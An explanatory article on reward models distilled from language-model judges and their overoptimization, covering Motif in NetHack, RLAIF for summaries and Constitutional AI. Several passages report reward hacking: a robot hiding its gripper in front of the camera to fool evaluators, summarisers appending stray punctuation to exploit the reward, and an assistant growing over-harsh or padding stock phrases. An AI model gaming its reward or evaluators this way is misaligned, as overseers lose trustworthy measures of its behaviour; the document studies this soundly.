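# Overoptimization of reward models distilled from language-model preference labels

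## Why language-model judgments are distilled into a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to collect more reward in future. For many tasks nobody can write a good formula for the reward, so researchers use a large language model's judgments. They show the language model a sample of pairs of results, ask which result in each pair is better, and train a small neural network to reproduce the answers as a score. The small network then supplies the reward. The known weakness of this method is overoptimization, in which behaviour improves with the score up to some point, then gets worse as the score keeps rising.

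One use is training game-playing agents. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had Meta's Llama 2 compare short messages from NetHack, a hard dungeon game, and trained an agent on the resulting reward. It achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Language models can also be trained on AI feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) replaced human raters with Google's PaLM 2 and used reinforcement learning to improve a model that had already learned to summarise Reddit posts from examples. People preferred the new model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, against 73% for a model trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. In robotics, the method began with human judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people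 to compare video clips of simulated robots. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can make these comparisons instead.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action; the environment changes and a reward follows. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing, usually a neural network that turns observations into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards

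$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

When the agent is a language model, the observation is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. Lee and colleagues gave a single reward at the end of the response and set γ to 1, so the return equalled that reward. A summariser needs one reward per summary, while a NetHack agent may need one at each of two billion steps.

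The task reward, which the environment itself gives, is often too rare to learn from. In one NetHack task, the agent gets 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down, and gets no reward before then. An agent that starts out acting at random will almost never get there. A person would know from the start that keys open doors and that picking one up is probably a good idea. Language models learn this sort of common sense from text, and Klissarov and colleagues built Motif to bring it into the reward.

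Other tasks have no task reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

### From comparisons to a score

The judge is the language model (or vision-language model) that researchers ask which of two observations or responses is better. Its answer for each pair, which can be first, second, or neither, is a preference label. In a game, the judge typically reads a caption, a text that describes the observation, such as the message NetHack prints when a monster dies. It doesn't need to understand the controls. Klissarov and colleagues rely on the old idea that evaluating is often easier than generating. A model that would play NetHack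 badly may still judge correctly that killing a monster is better than starving.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores, although a score out of ten would carry more information. To score consistently, a person has to keep the same scale from one day to the next, which a comparison doesn't require. They also ran a test without human inconsistency, training the reward network on exact reward totals in one condition and on comparisons in another. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much there that it is hard to predict. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. These results are not evidence about language models, which may well score as consistently as they compare.

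A pile of preference labels is not yet a reward. To get one, all the systems above use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a score *r* and ties the scores to the probability that item *a* beats item *b*:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Suppose the network scores a message about a killed monster at 1.5 and a message about walking into a wall at 0.5. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the kill is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the judge preferred the kill and 1.31 if it preferred the wall, and training adjusts the scores to keep these penalties small over the whole sample. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between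 two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The formula uses only the difference between the two messages' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 73%. The scores have no natural zero, so the designers must decide which scores should count as a reward and which as nothing. The labels also constrain the network only where the judge made comparisons. For an observation unlike any in the sample, the score depends on how the trained network happens to generalize.

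The resulting network is the distilled reward model. Training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one is usually called "distillation", and Lee and colleagues point out that training a reward model on AI labels is an example.

### What one query per step would cost

Designers of game-playing agents rarely consider replacing the small network with a call to the judge at every step, because the judge is too slow. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes ONI, a system that trains a NetHack agent while a language model labels the agent's captions in the background. A run of 2 billion steps takes 19 to 20 hours. In that time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one high-end GPU labels about 810,000 captions.

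The judge labels 11 or 12 captions a second, while the agent takes about 28,000 steps a second, so there is one label for roughly every 2,500 steps. At the judge's rate, one query for each of the 2 billion steps would take about five and a half years.

That estimate is crude, and the time could be reduced. About 2,500 GPUs running in parallel would keep pace with the agent. Klissarov and colleagues report that only 10% to 20% of NetHack screens show a message, and skipping the rest would cut the five and a half years to between six and thirteen months on one GPU. But this calculation assumes a small judge, while Motif's had 70 billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning before each answer. A small reward network needs little computation by comparison. ONI ran at 26,000 steps a second while training one kind of reward network alongside the agent, compared with 30,000 without it.

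Using the judge directly during training is more practical for language models, because each response needs only one reward. Lee and colleagues did this without a distilled reward model, having the judge score each response from 1 to 10 and using the score as the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the reward model was distilled from a judge of the same size. Some of that advantage came from longer summaries, but the direct version still led by 65% to 59% after a correction for length.

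Distillation was therefore a choice for summaries of this kind. It allows the use of a better judge, because a model that labels a fixed set of pairs before reinforcement learning begins can be large and slow. For direct scoring, Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 to reduce computation. When that model was used to label summaries, its labels matched human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2.

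### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means training past the point where further increases in the learned reward make results worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook. An overfitted reward model does well on the pairs it trained on but badly on new pairs of the same kind. Overoptimization can occur even when the reward model does well on those new pairs, because the policy starts to produce pairs of a different kind as it trains.

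To see it happen, one needs a gold signal, a more trusted measure of quality that plays no part in the training. One also needs some way to say how far training has moved the policy, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a fixed reference policy, often the policy as it stood before training:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

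The KL divergence of the trained policy π from the reference policy π₀ is the average, over outputs sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under π and its probability under π₀. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows as π produces outputs that π₀ would rarely produce.

The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the smaller models. As the KL divergence grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores went on rising. For reinforcement learning the gold score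 followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

with β, the term that drags the curve down, smaller for larger reward models.

The true score does not have to fall when a policy is optimized against the small model. Suppose the small model's score were the true score plus independent random noise. Gao and colleagues show that, if both the true score and the noise were normally distributed, the true score would keep rising, but more slowly than the small model's score. If the two had equal variance, half of each gain in the small model's score would be real. The smaller gains would be disappointing, but they would not be overoptimization. For the true score to fall, the small model's errors must be concentrated in particular kinds of responses that the policy can learn to produce.

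More labels help, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the same set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain that the gold model registers grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, and so raises the ceiling by about 41% (arithmetic), provided *K* grows to match. Their experiments chose among or reweighted responses that a fixed language model had already written, and they leave policy training to future work. Like the curve of Gao and colleagues, the result is about text. Nobody should assume that its constants, or even its shape, carry over to an agent in a dungeon.

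### Two gaps

In both of these experiments, the large model was right by definition. A real judge can be wrong, so the reward can have two kinds of error. Distillation error is the difference between the distilled reward model's verdict and the one the judge would give. Judge error is the difference between the judge's verdict and what the designers want. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction when they list the limits of their work. Their experiment captures the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

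Distillation error occurs when a reward model fails to reproduce the judgments of the language model it learned from. Suppose the language model is a head examiner who marks forty essays, and the reward model is an assistant who learns from those marks how to grade the remaining thousand. The good essays among the forty happened to be long, so the assistant learns to give high marks for length. Students notice and pad their essays, and the assistant's marks rise even though the head examiner would fail the padded essays. Judge error occurs when the language model's own judgments differ from what it is supposed to reward. If the school wants to reward understanding but the head examiner favors confident prose, she will give a top mark to a student who writes fluently without understanding the material, even when she grades the essay herself.

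Both kinds of error have occurred in practice, in work that predates language-model judges. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the video game Pong using only comparisons from the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The comparisons came from a program that read the game's true reward, so they were correct and the error was entirely in the reward model. OpenAI describes the other case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the human evaluators, so a reward model that copied their judgments perfectly would also have rewarded the behavior.

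The two problems also needed different fixes. For Pong, the fix was to keep collecting comparisons as the agent's play changed. For the robot, it was to add thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. Neither fix would have solved the other problem. More comparisons from the same misleading camera would have produced more approval of the fake grasp, and visual aids would not have helped in Pong, where the comparisons came from a program that already had access to the score.

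A reward model distilled from a language-model judge can be wrong because the small network copies the judge inaccurately (distillation error) or because the judge itself is wrong (judge error). Asking the judge about the agent's latest behaviour and retraining the network can reduce distillation error, but the network then also copies the judge's mistakes more closely. A larger judge or a fuller caption can reduce judge error, but the network may still misjudge behaviour outside its training sample.

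Judge error does the most harm when it is consistent. Random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, but if the judge has a consistent bias, the reward model learns it more thoroughly as labels are added. When Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with enough random noise to change 33.6% of the labels, the attainable gain still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way.

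We also can't tell from a single accuracy figure how much damage either error will do. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models for summarisation, each on labels from a different prompt, and tested both on held-out human preferences. The first agreed with people on 77.9% of pairs and the second on 74.2%, but reinforcement learning with the second produced the better policy.

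## How the distilled reward is built, step by step

Motif is a good system to follow because its designers ran each stage only once, from collecting game screens to training the agent. Each stage loses some information. Some of that loss is harmless and some even helps, but the agent's reward can only reflect the information that remains.

This section illustrates Motif's procedure with two real NetHack messages, "The door opens." and "You kick the kitten. The kitten jumps, nimbly evading your kick." All the scores given for these messages are invented.

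### From game screens to labels

Klissarov and colleagues started with an existing NetHack agent that learns from the game score. They trained it for a billion steps with each of ten random seeds, recording 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. The recordings contain about 10 million observations, from weak play early in training to better play later, but no actions or rewards. Drawing observations at random also removes what came before and after each one, so the message "The door opens." could come from a healthy character or from one about to starve.

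The designers then drew 500,000 pairs, which can cover at most a tenth of the observations. They must have favoured screens that show a message. Since 80% to 90% of NetHack screens show none, a random draw would have paired two blanks at least 64% of the time. Only 5% to 10% of the pairs had identical messages, even counting two blanks as identical. The labels therefore contain little information about the long stretches of the game without messages.

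For each pair, the judge, which is the chat version of Llama 2, receives only the two messages, without the map, health total or inventory. The prompt instructs it to begin its reasoning with background knowledge about NetHack and the goal of the game. The prompt also includes a hint to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. The judge then analyses both messages, compares them, and answers 1, 2 or none. A short program searches the text for the answer, prompts the judge once more if it can't find one, and drops the pair if the second attempt fails. It marks identical messages as "none" without querying the judge.

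The dataset includes only the judge's answer, not its reasoning, which can be wrong even when the answer looks sensible. In one published example, the judge compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It preferred the first, partly because a staircase suggests a way deeper into the dungeon, but the staircase in the message leads up. The label is 1, as it would have been if the judge had read the message correctly.

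In another example, the judge compared an empty message with "It's solid stone." and answered "none". It added that a description of the player's surroundings, inventory and current floor would be more helpful. This criticism of the captions is fair, but the search program discarded it too.

Suppose the judge prefers the door to the kitten. The label doesn't record whether the choice was close, or whether the judge rejected the kitten because kicking a pet is cruel or because it wastes a turn.

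### From labels to a score

The reward model is a small convolutional network that takes the characters of a message as input and outputs one number. Unlike the judge, it starts with no knowledge of English or NetHack, so it has to learn from the labels alone that "opens" tends to be good and "kick" tends to be bad. The designers trained it for ten passes over 80% of the pairs and kept the other 20% to check it. The loss is the Bradley-Terry penalty plus a term that pulls the two scores together when the judge answered "none".

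Suppose the trained network gives the door message a score of 2.1 and the kitten message a score of −0.9 (both scores are invented). The difference is 3, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the door message is about 95%. The message is the network's only input, so "The door opens." scores 2.1 wherever it appears.

Klissarov and colleagues examined what the network had learned by using it to rank messages it had not trained on. As expected, messages about opening doors, finding hidden passages, killing monsters and descending stairs ranked near the top. The most preferred messages also included "It's a wall." and a message about being bitten by a black naga hatchling. The bite message may have ranked highly because of the hint about killing monsters. The wall message is harder to explain. The judge may have preferred it, or the network may have learned the judge's preferences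 inaccurately. Distinguishing between these explanations would require asking the judge about that message, because the ranking alone can't separate them.

### From a score to a reward

The designers next normalise the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With an invented mean of 0.6 and standard deviation of 1.5, the door's score becomes 1.0 and the kitten's becomes −1.0. This step loses no information because it only changes the units.

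The step after it loses a great deal. The reward for a message *m* is

$$r_{\text{learned}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[r(m) \ge \varepsilon]\,\frac{r(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

where *r* is the normalised score, ε is its median, and *N* is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the episode, a division that makes repeats worth less. The bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the median and 0 if it doesn't. If the median is −0.1 (invented), the door keeps its full 1.0 the first time it opens, and the kitten goes to 0.

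Every other message in the bottom half also gets a reward of 0. The lowest-ranked messages include "You collapse under your load." and one in which the player eats an orange and feels weak. After the cut, they all get the same reward as the dullest message just below the median. The designers made the cut because they expected labels from an imperfect judge to be noisy, and they acknowledge that it also discards meaning.

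The cut also sets the reward's zero point, which comparisons alone can't determine. Motif's learned reward consists almost entirely of bonuses, though small penalties are possible. With the invented numbers above, a message scored at −0.05 would survive the cut and give the agent a small penalty, while kicking the kitten would bring no penalty.

The agent's full reward is a weighted sum:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{learned}} + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{task}}$$

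When the task was to maximise the game score, both weights were 0.1. If opening the door earns a learned reward of 1.0 but no points, the total reward is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.1. For the other tasks, the designers raised the weight of the task reward to 10. They could also set it to zero, which leaves only the learned reward. The agent receives only the sum, so it can't tell whether the reward for an event came from the judge's preferences or from the game.

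The agent trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they led to a better return than expected. PPO discourages large changes in any single update. In Motif, the training objective stops rewarding further change in an action's probability once it has changed by about 10% in an update. This doesn't limit how much the policy can change over two billion steps. The agent's network takes in the message, the character's statistics and part of the map, which is more information than the reward model receives.

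The judge is not used during this training. Klissarov and colleagues left the reward model unchanged "for simplicity", whereas in ONI labelling continued while the agent played. If Motif's agent finds a pointless way to make "The door opens." appear, it still gets the reward, regardless of how the judge would label the behaviour.

The whole procedure takes fairly little compute. Klissarov and colleagues report with their released code that labelling 100,000 pairs takes roughly 72 GPU hours with the 70-billion-parameter judge and 32 with the 7-billion one. At that rate, the full dataset would take about 360 GPU hours with the larger judge. The researchers expect 100,000 pairs to be enough to roughly reproduce most of their results.

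### What the learned reward achieved

In Motif's main result, averaged over ten seeds, agents trained only on the learned reward got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both rewards did better still. The agents with only the learned reward never received the score, so the score can serve as a gold signal for them.

The distilled reward isn't fully independent of the game score, because the hint in the prompt asked for agents that maximise the score and the observations came from agents trained on it. Klissarov and colleagues therefore also tried a prompt with no hint, so the judge had to infer the goal of NetHack. The resulting agent still performed well, though clearly worse than the one whose judge had the hint. In another control, they gave the agent a reward of 1 for every message, without a judge, and this was not competitive. So the judge's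 ranking matters, and the agent isn't just benefiting from being rewarded for reaching screens with text.

The learned reward can work better than the real one, probably because the judge rewards events that tend to come before success. Opening a door earns no points, but it leads to places where there are points, and an agent rewarded at the door doesn't have to work out the connection. The learned reward thus resembles what reinforcement learning calls a value function, which estimates the future return from a given situation. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tested for this resemblance in three domains in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. The learned reward correlated more strongly with the value functions of well-trained agents than with those of beginners, and in the word game Wordle it correlated almost perfectly with that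 of a near-optimal player.

In NetHack, an agent trained on the score hurries down the dungeon and meets monsters it is too weak to fight. An agent trained only on the learned reward kills more monsters, gains more experience and lives longer. The score-trained agent kills its own pet 99.4% of the time, because the kill earns points and the pet can no longer take kills that the agent would have scored. The agent with the learned reward kills its pet 33.4% of the time, though with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across seeds. Messages about hurting the pet rank near the bottom, and the median cut sets their reward to zero, so this agent probably spares its pet because it gains nothing by killing it, rather than because it is penalized.

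Klissarov and colleagues labelled the same pairs with the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, then trained agents to reach the third level of the dungeon using both rewards. The agents' success rate rose with the size of the judge. The comparison covers only three models from one family, all from 2023, but the trend is what we would expect if larger judges made fewer mistakes. A larger judge still can't recover information that the messages leave out.

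Changing one sentence in the prompt had large effects too. When the prompt favoured collecting gold, the agent collected 106% more than with no hint. A prompt that favoured combat produced 150% more kills, and one that favoured descending produced 17% more descents. The combat prompt also moved the message "Really attack the little dog?" up the ranking, because it didn't exclude attacks on pets and neither did the resulting reward model.

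### The same pipeline for a language model

Lee and colleagues call it "canonical RLAIF" when a language model learns from a distilled reward model. It has the same stages as Motif but loses less information.

| Stage | Motif | Canonical RLAIF for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | Two game messages, without their context | Two summaries and the original post |
| Label | 1, 2 or none | A probability for each summary, such as 0.6 and 0.4 |
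| Reward model | Small network that starts without any knowledge of language | Small PaLM 2 model that has already learned to summarise |
| When the reward arrives | At any step that shows a message | Once, at the end of the summary |
| Limit on the policy's total movement | None | KL penalty for leaving the starting model |

Lee and colleagues took summaries from an existing set of about 92,000 human comparisons and replaced the human labels with labels from PaLM 2. PaLM 2 first writes out its reasoning. The program then reads the probabilities PaLM 2 assigns to "1" and "2", rather than searching for a final answer. It repeats the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the probabilities for each summary. The label still doesn't include the reasoning, but it now shows how close the choice was.

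Distillation can also remove some of the judge's errors. When the smallest PaLM 2 was the judge, its labels matched human preferences on 62.7% of pairs, while a reward model trained on those labels matched them on 66.4%. This is only a rough comparison because the two figures come from different test pairs, but there is good reason to expect an improvement. On 56% of pairs, that judge picked the same position even after the two summaries were swapped. A reward model scores one summary at a time, so position can't affect its score. But with the largest PaLM 2 as judge, the reward model matched human preferences less often than the judge did.

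The policy then trains to maximise

$$(1-\beta)\,r(y \mid x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where *x* is the post, *y* is the summary, π₀ is the starting model and β is 0.05. The penalty is supposed to stop the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It didn't stop everything. The trained models often added stray full stops or spaces to the end of their summaries, which Lee and colleagues suspect was a way of exploiting the reward. They removed these with a program before the human raters saw the summaries, so the published win rates don't reflect the fault.

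They also chose the final policy without relying on the reward model. They took four versions that scored well during training, had a language model compare those versions' responses with the starting model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves.

The same method worked for dialogue. When comparing responses for helpfulness, people preferred the model trained on language-model labels to the starting model 63% of the time, compared with 64% for a model trained on human labels. Raters judged 88% of responses from the model trained on language-model labels harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

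### Other ways to get a reward from a language model

Klissarov and colleagues tested asking the model for comparisons against three other ways to build a reward, using web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The alternatives were asking the model for a score from 0 to 5, having it write the reward as computer code, and measuring the similarity between a neural network's numerical representations of an observation and of a description of the goal. The agents received no reward from the environment.

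The reward distilled from comparisons was the only one that worked in all four domains. Direct scoring did nearly as well on the web tasks, which are short, but much worse on NetHack. The similarity measure did worst overall.

This seems to conflict with the result for summaries, where direct scoring beat the distilled reward model. The scoring methods may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues averaged the scores from 1 to 10, weighted by their probabilities, which can distinguish two summaries that would both get a 7. For NetHack, the model was prompted for a single number from 0 to 5, a scale probably too coarse to distinguish many routine game messages. The tasks may also matter, since a summary is a finished product and a game message is a fragment. No experiment has tested these explanations separately, so neither method has been shown to be better in general.

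In MetaWorld, with camera images as input, reward code written by OpenAI's GPT-4o led to 79% success when the prompt included an expert demonstration and 0% when it didn't. Comparisons derived from PaliGemma, a much smaller vision-language model, led to 72% without a demonstration. PaliGemma was prompted to judge whether each image satisfied the task, one image at a time, rather than to compare images directly.

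Klissarov and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose the actions directly. It matched the agents trained on the distilled reward only on the web tasks. Part of the reason may be that language models were poor at predicting what happens next in these environments. A model predicted the next observation correctly 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack.

The distilled rewards had an average result of 89.93, compared with 86.3 for rewards that people had designed for each environment. On one MetaWorld task, preferences from PaliGemma, the judge, had produced only 15% success, and its descriptions of the images were poor. The researchers trained it further on images with captions written by GPT-4o, and about a hundred examples produced a large improvement. The 89.93 average uses the results from after this extra training.

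### One reward for each skill

Motif reduces all of the judge's knowledge of NetHack to a single score per message. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a separate reward model for each of five skills, such as exploring a level, going down, or trading with shopkeepers. The researchers described the skills in plain language, and a newer judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled pairs separately for each one. A larger model wrote the code that decides when a skill starts and stops and which one to use next.

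Their first experiments showed that messages alone gave the judge too little context for such specific preferences. For example, a message about a door doesn't help the judge decide whether an agent is going up or down. They therefore added the dungeon level and the character's experience level, and had the judge compare changes over 100 steps instead of single moments. They gave the reward models the same information. This restores some of the history that Motif discards, but it still doesn't show how the agent brought about those changes.

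MaestroMotif reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 46% of attempts. Motif reached them in 9%, even though it had trained specifically for that task and MaestroMotif had not. MaestroMotif reached the level where the Oracle lives in 29% of attempts, and Motif in 2%. An agent trained on the task reward and the game score together reached the Mines in 3.2% of attempts and the Oracle's level in 0%. MaestroMotif also had some success at instructions with several parts. When told to gain experience on the first level, then find a shopkeeper and sell an item, it succeeded 7% of the time, and Motif never did.

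These gains can't all be due to better rewards. Compared with Motif, the system has a newer judge, fuller captions, several rewards instead of one, and a program that directs the agent. The way the skills were trained also mattered. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in separate episodes, most skills didn't improve even on their own learned rewards. For example, an agent that can't yet survive the trip to a shop can't practice trading there, even if the reward model scores sales well.

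## Soft labels, ties and cycles in the judge's preferences

A judge's preference between two outputs can be strong or slight. Sometimes the judge declines to choose, and sometimes its preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Bradley-Terry formula turns all of these into differences between scores. Some of those differences reflect the judge's preferences and others result from how the designers recorded its answers, but training optimizes the policy for both.

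### Reading the answer

Motif takes the label from the judge's written answer. With most of their prompts, Klissarov and colleagues got a usable answer for about 90% of pairs. They sampled one answer per pair at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the judge's text nearly the same on every attempt. A temperature of *T* raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1.

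Suppose that the judge would choose 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, and that everything depends on that one word. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, so the label is 1 on 98% of attempts. The label for this near coin toss looks the same as the label for an obvious choice. (A judge that reasons first makes much of its choice earlier in the text, so this calculation is only a rough guide to Motif.)

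Lee and colleagues keep PaLM 2's probabilities instead, as a soft label such as 0.6 against 0.4. They average over both orders of the two responses because the judges have position bias, a tendency to favour the response in a particular position regardless of content. The largest PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and the middle size on 21%. When this happened, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second.

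Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders cancels this bias, but the stronger the bias, the less of the judge's preference remains in the average. Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. The average is 0.6, a slight preference for A. A more biased judge might give 0.99 and 0.03, which average 0.51, almost no preference.

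Motif queries each pair only once. Its pairs are random, so any given message is as likely to come first as second, and position bias acts like random noise in the labels. If the judge went by content on half of the pairs and by position on the other half, it would pick the better message 75% of the time. This weakens the preferences but doesn't favour any particular message. Random order doesn't cancel biases that depend on the messages themselves. For example, Klissarov and colleagues noticed that their judge tended to prefer longer messages.

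### How labels set the size of the reward

Let *g* be the gap between the two scores and *p* the label's probability for the first response. The penalty for the pair is

$$L(g) = -p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(g)), \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Its slope is σ(*g*) − *p*, so training widens the gap while the predicted probability is below the label and narrows it when the prediction is too high. The two forces balance at

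$$g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Label for the first response | Score gap that fits it exactly |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 (hard label) | No finite gap |

A hard label has no balance point, because the push toward a wider gap weakens but never stops. The slope of the loss is −0.40 at a gap of 0.41, −0.05 at 3 and −0.007 at 5. In practice, the final gap depends on the other pairs, the limits of the network and the number of training passes, which have little to do with how much better the first response is.

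Whether this matters depends on how the policy uses the scores. If it had only two responses to choose from and no KL penalty, it would learn to pick the higher-scoring one whatever the gap. With a KL penalty, the size of the gap matters a great deal. The policy that maximises the objective of Lee and colleagues satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,g\right)$$

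for any two responses *a* and *b*, where *g* is now the score of *a* minus that of *b*. Their β of 0.05 makes the multiplier of *g* equal to 19. A gap of 0.41 therefore multiplies the odds of the better-scoring response by about 2,200, and a gap of 1 multiplies them by about 180 million. Take a strange response that the starting model produces a million times less often than a normal one. With a gap of 0.41 in its favour it would still be rare, at about one for every 450 normal responses. With a gap of 1 it would almost completely replace the normal response. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

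Gaps in reward also determine how different good qualities are weighed against each other. Suppose a judge prefers a summary with the right date to one with the wrong date with probability 0.9, and prefers a friendly closing line to none with probability 0.6. If the labels are soft and each pair differs in only one of these respects, the gap is 2.20 for the right date and 0.41 for the friendly line, so a policy would lose reward by giving up a correct date for a friendly line. With hard labels, both kinds of pair are labeled 1, and both gaps grow for as long as training continues. If more pairs in the sample differ in the friendly line than in the date, the friendly line may end up with the larger gap. Enough pairs in which the two qualities conflict would correct this.

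Game-playing agents face the same problem. Motif rescales its scores, which would undo inflation that affected all messages equally. But its NetHack agent adds up rewards over many steps, so if hard labels inflate one message's score more than another's, the agent will give up too much other reward to see the inflated one.

Soft labels record how sure the judge is that one response is better, but the Bradley-Terry formula treats this as how much better it is. A judge may be 99% sure that a summary with a correctly spelled name is better than an otherwise identical one with a typo. The formula converts this to a reward gap of 4.60, twice the value of the correct date in the example above, even though the improvement is much smaller.

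### Clamping overconfident labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) compared label formats while training a chat assistant at Anthropic to be harmless. They gave the judge a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle for choosing the less harmful one. They turned the judge's probabilities for the two replies into soft labels for 182,831 pairs, and trained a reward model on these and human helpfulness labels.

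When the judge answered without reasoning first, soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so answers it gave a 60% probability were right about 60% of the time.

Reasoning made the judge's probabilities poorly calibrated, because by the end of it the judge had usually stated which reply it preferred, so the probability of that answer was close to 1. The researchers therefore clamped the labels, replacing any probability outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly and 40% to 60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

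A label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.60 between the two responses' reward scores, and clamping the label to 0.6 reduces that gap to 0.41. But if the judge's reasoning had already pushed nearly all the labels close to 0 or 1, clamping turned nearly all of them into 0.4 or 0.6 and couldn't restore the difference between close calls and obvious ones. The benefit of clamping probably came from keeping the reward scores close together.

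The clamp compresses the scores more than the table suggests. Suppose the judge firmly prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so that all three labels are 0.6 after clamping. Matching the labels for A over B and B over C requires a score gap of 0.41 for each pair. This would put A ahead of C by 0.81, implying a 69% probability that A is preferred, but the label for that pair is also 0.6. If the three pairs are equally common, the best compromise is a gap of 0.27 for each step and 0.54 overall. Even with a long ranking of responses and labels for every pair, the best and worst end up only about 0.8 apart.

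The result is hard to interpret because all the runs used the same reinforcement learning settings. Smaller scores may therefore also have pushed the policy less strongly away from the starting model, as a stronger KL penalty would. Testing whether the label format itself mattered would require comparing policies that had moved equally far from the starting model.

Bai and colleagues found that the assistant could still overoptimize. With too much training, it responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them.

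A more direct way to get soft labels from a reasoning judge is to sample its reasoning several times and average the results. Lee and colleagues tried this at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, and agreement with human preferences fell. Other ways to soften labels include pooling several judges and flipping some labels at random, as in AlpacaFarm, a system that simulates human raters.

*Constitutional AI* links label format to something like overoptimization in its remark about extreme responses, but this observation is qualitative, with no curve comparing clamped and unclamped labels against a gold signal. The accuracy results of Lee and colleagues show little about softness, because the researchers round each soft label to a hard one before measuring how well it matches human preferences, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

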